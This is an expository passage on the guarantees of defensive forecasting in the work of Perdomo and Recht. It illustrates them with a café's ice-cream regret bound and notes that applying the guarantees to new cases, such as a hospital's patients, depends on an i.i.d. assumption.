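There is also a good case for valuing the guarantee itself, because people can rely on it when making decisions. Suppose a café decides each morning what share of its ice cream to take out of storage. Demand is 1 on sunny days and 0 on others, and the café's loss is the squared difference between demand and the share it took out. Perdomo and Recht construct forecasts of sunshine for which a café that treats them as true probabilities loses at most 2√(2T) more over T days than it would have lost with the best constant share, chosen with hindsight. Over 10,000 days this is less than 0.03 a day. The bound holds whatever the weather. But it does not rule out large losses if even the best constant share would have done poorly.

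These guarantees cover the record of past forecasts, and extending them to new cases requires an assumption about the data. Perdomo and Recht show that if the cases are i.i.d., one can run a defensive forecaster through old records, pick one of its daily forecasting rules at random and apply it to new cases with nearly the same guarantee on average. A hospital could forecast its patients' risks this way. If it later admits a different kind of patient, the i.i.d. assumption fails and the forecasts may be wrong. A forecaster who keeps receiving outcomes can correct later forecasts, but only once such errors have occurred.
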